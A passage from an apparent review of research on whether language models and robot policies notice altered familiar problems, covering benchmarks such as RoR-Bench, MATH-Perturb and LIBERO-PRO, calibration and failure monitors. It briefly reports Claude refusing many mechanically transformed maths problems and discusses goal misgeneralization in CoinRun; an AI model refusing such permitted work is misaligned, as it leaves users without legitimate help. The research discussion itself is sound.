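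Choosing a detector for a given kind of shift is also difficult. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* found that the ranking of detectors depends on how far the inputs have shifted and how the network arranges its features. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near inputs, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. In fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how much of an input's features lay outside the usual directions.

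The same study offers a partial remedy. It uses how tightly a network's features cluster by class in the training data to predict a shortlist of promising detectors, without needing any unfamiliar examples. In a test on a type of network not used to develop the predictor, the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best one available by 55% to 80% less, on average, than any single fixed choice did. However, the user still has to pick from the shortlist, and the measured gain assumes that they pick the best detector on it.

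Identifying the shift in advance helps most when developers can also collect examples of it. They can then train a classifier to recognise the change directly, as the oracle does, instead of relying on a general detector. For a robot that reaches for a missing bottle, this would mean training the classifier on recorded scenes with and without the bottle. That could work well for the bottle, but it would not help with changes that nobody had thought to record.

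## Do language models notice when a well-known problem has been changed?

To test whether a language model notices such changes, researchers take a problem whose solution appears in many books and web pages, change a word or phrase so that the right answer is different, and give the model both versions. A model that solves only the original may be repeating a solution from its training text. But the altered problem could also be harder or unclear, or the model could be treating the change as a mistake and answering the original question.

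### A boat that drifts

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, give this example, slightly reworded here:

*Original.* A boat moves at 15 km/h in still water, and the river flows at 3 km/h. The boat takes 8 hours to travel downstream from A to B. How long does it take to return to A?

*Altered.* A boat moves at 15 km/h in still water, and the river flows at 3 km/h. The boat drifts for 8 hours from A, upstream, to B, downstream. How long does it take to return to A?

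In the original problem, the boat travels 144 km downstream at 18 km/h and returns at 12 km/h, so the return takes 12 hours. In the changed version, the boat drifts downstream. It moves only as fast as the river, so it covers 24 km and needs 2 hours to return. OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, answered 12 hours both times. It made the same mistake when "floating" replaced "drifting", but it recognised the change when the problem used both words. So it probably knew what a drifting boat does but didn't apply that knowledge when only one word signalled the change.

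Yan and colleagues built RoR-Bench, a benchmark that pairs original problems with altered versions. It has 158 text problems and 57 image problems, all in Chinese. Seventeen people collected brain teasers and children's puzzles from the web and altered them. Each altered problem had to require a different method from the original, so they could not change only the numbers. The researchers gave each text problem five times to each of 23 models, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a key.

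The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the text problems. The "guarantee" is a sentence telling the model that the problem contains no errors and that it should follow the literal wording. "Original shown" means the model also received the original problem with its solution.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with guarantee | Altered, original shown | Altered, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
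| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 35.7 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 29.5 | 38.5 |

Across all the models, accuracy was 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The top three models in the table are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This helped on the originals but gave no clear advantage on the altered versions.

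Showing models the original problem helped only modestly, even though it should make the change easy to find. In one pair of problems, four people have to cross a river with a single swimming ring. In the original, they have to keep carrying the ring back. In the altered version, only people who can't swim need the ring, and three of the four can swim, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. o1 still had somebody bring the ring back, even when it was shown the original and its solution.

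The image problems used well-known optical illusions, and accuracy fell by 35 points on average. GPT-4.5 fell from 91% on the originals to 18% on the changed versions, while Amazon's Nova-Pro fell only from 60% to 52%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that the OpenAI models with the steepest drops often began by identifying the famous illusion. This helps when the picture and question are unchanged, but it can lead a model to answer as if the illusion were the original and miss a changed detail.

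### Altered puzzles and altered mathematics

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to produce 149 versions, each with a different answer. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The researchers describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect, which would mean a drop of about 40 percentage points for o3.

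The study calls the main error "phantom recall", in which a model reproduces the solution to the original puzzle or a rationale that no longer fits. Another common error was over-elaboration, in which a model gives a complicated solution to a puzzle that has become trivial. The study also split 50 solutions by five small open models into single steps. About half the steps were logically sound, and between 25% and 35% reached a wrong conclusion. The most common faults in the premises were too little evidence (24–27%) and unsupported assumptions (21–23%). These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o classified the steps and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time. The categories also describe faults in logic, so they don't show how many of the errors carried over from the original puzzle.

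Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then told the small models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, but the best of the five solved only 56.4% of the altered puzzles.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had twelve doctoral students alter 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school mathematics competitions. The students wrote a simple and a hard variation of each problem, both with a different answer from the original. The original method still works on the simple variation but not on the hard one.

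| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

A model that had only memorised answers would also fail the simple alterations. The best models lost almost no accuracy on those, so anything they recite on the hard alterations must be mainly methods rather than answers.

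In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting around a table, and the probability that they sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard alteration, the three people give presentations in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. Of the 720 ways to choose three presenters in order, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together and gave 1/12. Over 20 repeats of the question, it was right half the time.

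The hard alterations also require harder mathematics, so memorisation can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Huang and colleagues examined problems that a model failed after solving an easier version. From 20 cases per model, they estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of these errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-mini made such errors on about a fifth of all problems, so memorised methods would account for roughly 8 of the 16 percentage points it lost. With only 20 cases, the true figure could easily be 4 or 12 points.

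Huang and colleagues also warn that giving a model the original problem and its solution can worsen its performance on the hard alterations, because the model may follow the example and miss the difference. The same aid helped a little on average in RoR-Bench, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

### Reasoning longer

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off to test whether a model that checks its work catches the change. Their 80 altered puzzles are far simpler than the originals. For example, one changes the famous puzzle in which a pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence by making the pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes.

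With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these puzzles fell from 67.7% to 37.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 66%. In the rabbit puzzle, a reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

Jang and colleagues also had another language model read the start of each solution and judge whether it correctly stated the altered condition. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B did so in 96% of its runs, but only 38% of those runs ended in the right answer. With reasoning off, it did so in 84% of runs, and 74% of those ended in the right answer. So a model can state the change correctly and still solve the old problem.

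Shorter reasoning can help with altered problems, but it isn't a general remedy. Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 51.5% on 34 altered problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On the original problems, the same limit lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 28.7%.

These models date from early 2025 or before. Stronger models had uneven results in tests from 2026. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models 20 probability problems on which intuition misleads, testing each model with and without a written chain of reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.59, compared with 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises. Reasoning helped nearly every model, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best, at 0.84. The benefit from reasoning doesn't necessarily contradict the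 earlier results, because extra work helps with a counterintuitive problem but not with a puzzle that has been made trivial.

One altered problem reverses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host then opens another. In the classic version, the prize is a car, and switching doors wins it two times out of three. Here the contestant wants a particular sheep, which the host can't tell from an ordinary one. The host opens another door with a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary one. This was certain to happen if the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, but only half as likely if the contestant had picked the car. The contestant's door therefore has the valuable sheep with probability 2/3, so staying is right, but several models still answered "switch".

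Recent models differ widely. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most altered riddles, while eight other models answered more than a third of them as if there were still a trick. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would do, first with a benchmark's own inputs and then with changed ones. GPT-5.2 got 99% right on the original inputs but scored −19.5 on the paper's measure of the change in accuracy, whereas Gemini 3 Pro scored +0.25. The original inputs were public and the changed ones were new, though the programs aren't famous puzzles.

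Extended reasoning doesn't help equally with every kind of trick question either. In *BrainBench* (2026), it raised the accuracy of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus by 20 points on questions whose answer is hidden in plain sight. But on questions that depend on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with reasoning got 47% right, while the much older GPT-4o mini got 73%. The negation results are relevant here because a negation is one of the smallest changes that can reverse an answer. However, BrainBench doesn't pair original questions with altered versions, so its figures don't measure how much accuracy drops when a question is changed.

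### Is it recitation?

A wrong answer that would have been right for the original problem is the best evidence that a model is reciting. For one test in *DS-1000*, a 2022 benchmark of data-science programming, researchers altered problems without making them harder, for instance by asking for a minimum instead of a maximum. OpenAI's Codex still gave the original answer in 36% of cases.

*ReverseMath* (2026) found the same behaviour in newer models after swapping a problem's given and unknown quantities. In one case the model correctly calculated −1, rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative, and changed its answer to 20, the original problem's answer. Models returned to the original answer more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in their training data. This is consistent with memory contributing to the error, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

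If a model gives the original problem's answer to the altered version, the altered problem was probably not just too hard, since a model that couldn't solve it would rarely arrive at that number. Researchers can also rule out difficulty by making the altered version no harder than the original. The drifting boat needs the same multiplication and division as the travelling one, and the altered puzzles in Jang and colleagues' study need almost no work. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes a program that changes one statement in a logic puzzle so that it has a new, unique solution but about the same difficulty.

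To check for ambiguity, moderators reviewed each pair in RoR-Bench to make sure that the altered version had only one reasonable answer, but some ambiguous problems may have slipped through, especially in translation. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other, so they never meet. In English, however, cars travelling "in opposite directions" may be approaching each other, an ambiguity that came up in GPT-4.5's output. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote an unambiguous version, in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west, and o1 still got the problem wrong. They didn't do this for every problem, and they instructed the grading model never to question the answer key, so it would not have flagged an ambiguous problem.

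Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded puzzles when a model gave an unintended but valid answer. They also turned 43 open questions into closed ones. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The original question was how the dog crossed, which allows many answers. The new question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This change rules out unintended interpretations, but it also gives the model a hint.

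A model may also answer the original problem because it treats the change as a typing error. This alternative explanation is the hardest to rule out because it predicts the same wrong answers as recitation. Treating the change as an error is sometimes reasonable. If nine out of ten people who typed the altered wording meant the famous puzzle, solving the famous puzzle would help most of them, although a benchmark would mark that answer wrong every time. But the answer should then mention the suspected error, and o1's answer to the boat problem didn't.

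The guarantee in RoR-Bench tests this explanation directly. It recovered about 5 of the 52 points of accuracy lost on the altered problems on average, and 11 of 56 for o1. The assumption of a typing error therefore seems to explain part of the drop but not most of it. Jang and colleagues tried three similar hints on the altered AIME problems, which raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, compared with 72.8% on the originals.

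Neither result is conclusive, because a model may disregard the guarantee too. Another of Jang and colleagues' examples includes an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), which a reasoning model treated as a typing error. The guarantee also made Gemini 2.0 Pro so literal that its accuracy on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. For example, when asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that the problem had not defined fairness.

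The table lists what each check can exclude when researchers apply it carefully.

| Check | A harder problem | Ambiguous wording | An assumed typing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered version no harder than the original | yes | no | no |
| Wrong answers match the original's answer | mostly | no | no |
| Independent review of the wording | no | mostly | no |
| Explicit rewording of the change | no | yes | partly |
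| Guarantee that there are no errors | no | no | partly |

No single check is enough, but the problem about cars that drive apart comes close. The question is easy, the explicit version is clear, and it would take several typing errors to produce its wording by accident. Failures like that one are good evidence that a familiar solution can override the stated conditions, though they don't show that this explains the whole 52-point drop.

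A model that recites memorised answers should also be sensitive to changes that don't affect the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) argues that a model relying on memory may keep its old answer when an edit changes the problem's meaning, and may fail when a paraphrase preserves it. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edit and keep it after the paraphrase. When Avena and colleagues disguised classic paradoxes but kept their structure, accuracy fell by over 20% on average. Some of the stronger models still recognised the originals, so this test may underestimate how much they depend on memory.

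Changes of form don't always cause trouble, though. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical transformations to the text of AIME problems. Most frontier models still performed well, although Claude refused many of the transformed problems. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

### Does confidence fall when the answer is wrong?

As with the robot that reached for a missing bottle, wrong answers alone don't show overconfidence. Researchers would have to record the model's confidence on the original and altered versions of each problem. They could then check whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and whether confidence is lower on the altered problems the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

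The benchmarks above mainly report accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model noticed the change. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models "confidently" reproduce old solutions, they are describing how the answers read. *MedEinst* (2026) similarly calls larger models overconfident because they keep to the usual diagnosis when a case contains subtle evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 60.9% of these traps, but that is an error rate, not a measure of confidence. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that research on how a model should fail has developed separately from research on altered problems. Most of the evidence on whether models notice changes is therefore indirect.

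If a model answers the same question several times and the answers differ, a user can treat the disagreement as a sign of low confidence. In RoR-Bench, o1 was right on 29.9% of its attempts at altered problems, and it solved 43.0% of the problems at least once in five attempts. If every independent attempt had the same 29.9% chance of success, it would have solved about 83% of them at least once. Instead, o1 failed all five times on 57% of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 65%. These failures are therefore systematic, and taking the most common of the five answers wouldn't correct them. Disagreement could still serve as a warning if the five wrong answers differed, but a model that repeats the original solution would give the same wrong answer each time, as o1 did with both "floating" and "drifting".

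Studies of stated confidence use ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence tracked accuracy much better in five reasoning models (average correlation 0.94) than in other models (0.48). Even so, models' reported confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the question. This could be a serious weakness on altered problems, because an altered puzzle looks as easy as the original, but results on ordinary questions can't show how serious it is.

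Reasoning can also make calibration worse. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. Confidence generally fell after solving, and calibration improved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially worse calibrated on logic problems. A chain of reasoning that follows a familiar but wrong method could have this effect, since each step would seem to support the answer. The study didn't test that explanation.

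Other work looks for the source of overconfidence in training and in the text models write. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that all the models it tested were overconfident, and that preventing them from writing certain phrases in their reasoning improved calibration. If these phrases raise confidence regardless of the problem, they would also raise it on altered problems.

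The closest evidence on abstention comes from 32 altered text problems in RoR-Bench that have no solution, such as finding the ball of different weight with an inaccurate balance. The right response is to say so, which isn't quite the same as abstaining out of uncertainty, but a model that always produces a solution does neither. Without help, o1 recognised 13.8% of them as unsolvable, GPT-4.5 13.1% and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. Yan and colleagues then added the guarantee and one worked example of another unsolvable problem. GPT-4.5 rose to 58.1% and o1 to 41.3%, so they could recognise many of these problems once they had seen that "no solution" was an acceptable answer. DeepSeek-R1 rose only to 11.3% and still offered solutions to most of the rest.

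## What do robot policies do when the scene or the instruction has changed?

A robot policy can repeat the movement it learned for a familiar scene even after someone has moved the object or asked for a different object. Language models can fail in much the same way when they recite the solution to a familiar puzzle that has been changed. The cause is easier to study in robots, because researchers can change the scene and the instruction separately and know exactly which demonstrations the policy learned from.

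### Learning from demonstrations

A VLA model usually starts as a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text. Developers then train it on recordings of a robot arm performing tasks correctly. Each moment in a recording supplies an observation $o$ (the camera images and the position of the arm), the written instruction $\ell$, and the movement $a$ that came next. In its simplest form, this imitation learning adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

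$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, \ell_i)$$

over all $N$ recorded moments, which makes the demonstrated movements as probable as possible. Other VLA models use a different loss, but they too learn to reproduce the demonstrations.

The loss depends on whether the movement is right, not on which input the policy used to choose it. Suppose that whenever one particular set of groceries is on the table, the task is to put the salad dressing in the basket. A policy that uses only the images can then fit the demonstrations as well as one that also uses the instruction. In terms of information,

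$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \le H(\ell \mid o)$$

The left-hand side is how much the instruction adds to predicting the movement, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same starting scene, that uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If every scene comes with a single task, the uncertainty is zero and the instruction adds nothing to the prediction. Both policies then fit the demonstrations, just as several sets of weights fitted the two-feature classifier's training data.

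### The LIBERO tasks

LIBERO simulates a robot arm with one camera facing the table and another on its wrist. It comes with 50 demonstrations per task, according to *Generative Visual Foresight Meets Task-Agnostic Pose Estimation in Robotic Table-Top Manipulation* (2025). *LIBERO* (2023) introduced the benchmark to study robots that learn one task after another, so it groups the tasks by the kind of knowledge they require.

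Three of the LIBERO suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task. In LIBERO-Object, it puts a different grocery item in a basket each time. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their starting places stay the same, but the robot has to do something different with them, such as turn on the stove or put the bowl on it. A fourth suite, LIBERO-100, has 100 tasks that are more varied, ten of which form a test set of long tasks called LIBERO-Long.

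The suites differ in how much of the task the robot can infer from the scene. LIBERO-Goal is the only suite where the robot needs the instruction to identify the task, and it needs it mainly at the start. Once the arm is halfway to the stove, the robot can infer the task from the arm's position.

The standard test uses the same tasks, objects and instructions as training. The starting positions differ so little that Zhou and colleagues call the changes almost invisible to the human eye. A policy that has memorized one movement for each scene can therefore score close to 100%.

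### Moved and replaced objects

To separate such policies from more flexible ones, Zhou and colleagues changed the scenes and instructions in LIBERO-PRO. Besides removing the salad dressing, they put alphabet soup in its place, and the robot made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. They also ran 50 episodes per task for each type of change. These are the success rates on LIBERO-Object, in per cent, for two VLA models:

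| Change | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 |
| Objects differ in colour, size or texture | 98 | 98 |
| Instruction reworded | 98 | 96 |
| Objects moved | 0 | 17 |
| Different task | 0 | 1 |
| Different surroundings | 0 | 73 |

The policy labelled OpenVLA is probably a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, since its score on the unaltered tasks matches that model's score elsewhere.

π0.5's 17% success rate with moved objects varied widely by item. It succeeded every time with the barbecue sauce, about half the time with the butter and a fifth of the time with the ketchup, but never with the other seven items. A policy that found objects by their appearance should have had some success with most of them.

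*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven types of change and also found that policies rely on position more than they should. For five of the policies, extra objects on the table barely lowered success, but moving the target lowered it sharply. Changing the arm's starting pose lowered success even more, from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

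The camera images clearly guide the arm, since success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues replaced them all with black frames. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the policies replay memorised movements therefore goes too far if it means that the policies don't use the images. The policies seem to lack a dependable link between the object's identity and the place they reach for.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested that link in a different simulator, VLABench, where π0.5 had learned to put a named fruit on a plate. When they swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, the robot grasped the named fruit in its new place in only 3 of 18 episodes. It may have aimed correctly more often, because the measure counts a failed grasp at the right fruit the same as a reach for the wrong object.

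### A new instruction for the same scene

In LIBERO-PRO, the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, most policies had a success rate close to zero.

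A success rate near zero doesn't show how the robot failed. It might have dropped the new object or not moved at all. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded results separately for the new target and the original one. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. In LIBERO-Object, all these objects had also appeared in training. Two of the policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images. The table gives percentages of trials, and "approached" includes any committed attempt to handle the object.

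| Policy | Setting | Approached new target | Approached original target | Completed new task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
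| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

So the typical failure is a competent performance of the task nobody asked for. Learning to predict future images didn't prevent it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues got the same result on the fruit task. They changed one word of the instruction, for example from "pear" to "peach", and the robot reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. Ten episodes are too few to establish that it always does so, because a policy that followed the new word a quarter of the time would still produce this result in about one of every 18 sets of 10 episodes.

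### Does the network represent the new target?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the policies lost information about the new word between processing the instruction and moving the arm. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal features as input, to identify which object the instruction named. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, even after fine-tuning for particular tasks.

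This result is less surprising than it may sound, because the probes used features computed from the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. The probes show that the network retains the name, but not that it links the name to the right object on the table.

Other tests show that the instruction does affect the robot's behaviour. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and GR00T N1.7's fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. Naming another object in the scene also changed the movements decoded from the network's intermediate layers, though less than a random sentence did. However, the movements can change without being directed towards the newly named object.

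The evidence suggests why the name fails to direct the arm but doesn't establish the cause. By a measure based on attention, the mechanism that passes information between parts of the input, the instruction contributed 26–28% of the input to π0.5's movements on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. These shares alone don't explain the failure, because a small contribution could still decide which object the robot reaches for. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce.

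Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5's features for different instructions clustered. Before fine-tuning, they clustered by the object named in the instruction, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. One would expect this change if the fine-tuning data paired each scene with one target, although Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the change causes the failures.

### Where the instruction was the only cue

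If policies disregard instructions because the scene already identifies the task, they should follow instructions in scenes that don't identify it. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this with OpenVLA-OFT in 21,350 LIBERO episodes. They started each scene as usual but gave the instruction for another task that was possible there. The simulator checked whether the robot had completed any of the tasks and recorded which one it completed first. They also made the instructions progressively harder to read, ending with random letters and an empty string.

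These are the results for a single policy trained on all the suites:

| Suite | What identifies the task in training | Follows a swapped instruction | Usual success with an unreadable instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | only the instruction | 98% | 10% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | instruction or position of the bowl | not tested | 82–86% |
| LIBERO-Object | instruction or set of objects | 0% | 100% |

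All ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks share the same goal, so there is no other task to swap in. A general inability to use language can't explain the 0%, because the same network produced all three rows and follows instructions almost perfectly in the scenes where it had to learn to.

When the instruction is unreadable on LIBERO-Goal, the policy carries out one default task, such as turning on the stove. This seems to conflict with Fei and colleagues, who reported a marked drop in success without instructions only on the long tasks. However, Xie and Alanwar cite the same study as finding that OpenVLA-OFT loses most of its success on LIBERO-Goal.

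The 98% also seems to contradict LIBERO-PRO, where success on different tasks was close to zero even in LIBERO-Goal. The results probably differ because Xie and Alanwar used ten instructions that the policy had already learned in that scene, which are much easier to follow than the new combinations of objects and actions that Zhou and colleagues created. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a policy could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when the instruction asked for both.

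A redundant instruction doesn't always lose all influence. Xie and Alanwar repeated the test with a second policy, π0.5, over 5,400 episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, it followed 97% of swapped instructions. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the new task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Jiang and colleagues used a different implementation of π0.5, which completed the new task in only 11.5% of episodes and the original in 69.5%. The instruction's influence therefore seems to depend on how the policy is trained as well as on what the demonstrations contain.

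The comparison between suites shows only a correlation, because the suites also differ in their objects and movements. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to make the instruction lose its influence deliberately. They painted a small square in the corner of every main-camera image in the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so that the image identified the task throughout training. If a redundant instruction always lost its influence, the new policy should have followed the colour.

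One policy was trained with squares whose colour perfectly predicted the task, but it learned almost nothing from the colour. When the colour indicated one task and the instruction named another, the policy completed the named task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the colour only 7–8% of the time.

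Xie and Alanwar suggest that a policy comes to rely on the cue it can process better when training begins. The base model could already process instructions, so it soon learned to predict the demonstrated actions from them, and the colour could add little. In LIBERO-Object, the policy may have relied on the arrangement of groceries because its image encoder already represents objects and their positions. The experiment doesn't test this explanation for LIBERO-Object, and a small square in the corner is a weaker cue than a whole table of groceries. But the experiment does show that a perfect correlation in the training data isn't enough to make a policy rely on the scene.

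### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can arise without demonstrations or instructions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving a reward for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

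In every training level, the agent had earned the same reward for going for the coin as for going to the end, so it could not learn from the reward to prefer one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. "Goal" here means the outcome that the agent's behaviour tends to produce.

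GR00T N1.7 fits this description when it puts the original item in the basket 91% of the time. The 42% of episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task fit less well, because the policy also lost the ability to complete a task. A robot that grasps at an empty spot partly fits, since it makes a practised movement that can no longer achieve anything. Someone monitoring a robot could recognize fumbling as a failure but might miss the smooth delivery of the wrong item.

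### From the simulator to real robots

Jiang and colleagues found the same preference for the original target on real robots, so it isn't an artefact of simulated images or physics. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 5.8% and 3.3% of trials, roughly as rarely as in LIBERO-Object. Instructions also contributed less to the policies' movements than in the LIBERO simulations, by the attention-based measure.

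But these results come from only six scenes with six objects each, and the researchers had fine-tuned both policies for this setting. The results don't show how often a robot would make the same error after training in many homes, with several tasks demonstrated in each. Judging by LIBERO-Goal, such training could help considerably, at least with the instructions used in training. The experiment also changed only the instruction, so the evidence on removed and moved objects still comes from simulation.

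### What the tests leave open about confidence

These experiments measured which object the robot approached and which task it completed, but not how confident the policy was, so they can't show whether it was overconfident. Showing this would require measuring the probabilities the policy assigns to its movements, or the output of a separate failure monitor.

The success rates show how large a monitor's error could be. Suppose a monitor learned from ordinary LIBERO-Object episodes to give GR00T N1.7 a 98.5% chance of success, and kept that estimate when the instruction named a new target. The policy completed the new task in 0.5% of trials, so the estimate would be 98 percentage points too high. The robot completed the original task in 90.9% of trials, so the estimate would be only about 8 points too high for that task. A monitor that had learned to predict whether the usual movement would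 succeed could therefore be nearly right about that movement while almost always being wrong about whether the robot would do what the user asked.

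## Can a robot policy's confidence warn of failure?

A policy's confidence in its next movement is a poor predictor of whether the attempt will succeed. Monitors trained on past attempts predict better, but mostly in scenes like those in their training data.

### The next movement and the whole task

Some VLA models choose movements much as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven tokens, one per dimension of the action, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. At time $t$ it gives every possible token $k$ in dimension $d$ a probability $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ and executes the most probable one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel average these top probabilities over the $D$ dimensions:

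$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k\, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

They then test whether $c_t$ can serve as the probability that the robot will complete the task. It may not, because the policy learned its probabilities from predicting the next movement in demonstrations, not from the outcomes of its own attempts.

The probability a policy gives its action tokens can be higher or lower than its probability of success. Suppose the gripper closes beside a bottle and misses it. In every demonstration, the arm moved to the basket after the gripper closed at that spot, so the policy may give each token a probability of 0.97 although the gripper is empty. Or suppose the arm can pass an obstacle on either side. If the policy splits the probability evenly between two tokens in one action dimension and gives the chosen token 0.99 in each of the other six, the average is 0.92, even though both paths would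 succeed.

Zollo and Zemel expect some connection between a policy's confidence and its success, because a policy tends to be both more certain and more successful in familiar states. If a familiar scene has been altered, the policy can remain confident and still fail.

### Calibration on the tasks a policy was tuned for

Zollo and Zemel tested four models on four LIBERO suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of them, with 500 simulated attempts for each of the 22 combinations. They mainly used the policy's confidence before its first movement. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the ECE tended to be lower on suites where the policy succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA didn't clearly show this pattern, perhaps because their tokens are compressed codes that don't correspond to single dimensions of movement. Some of the good calibration arose because a policy's average confidence was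 close to its success rate, but a constant confidence didn't reproduce the whole pattern.

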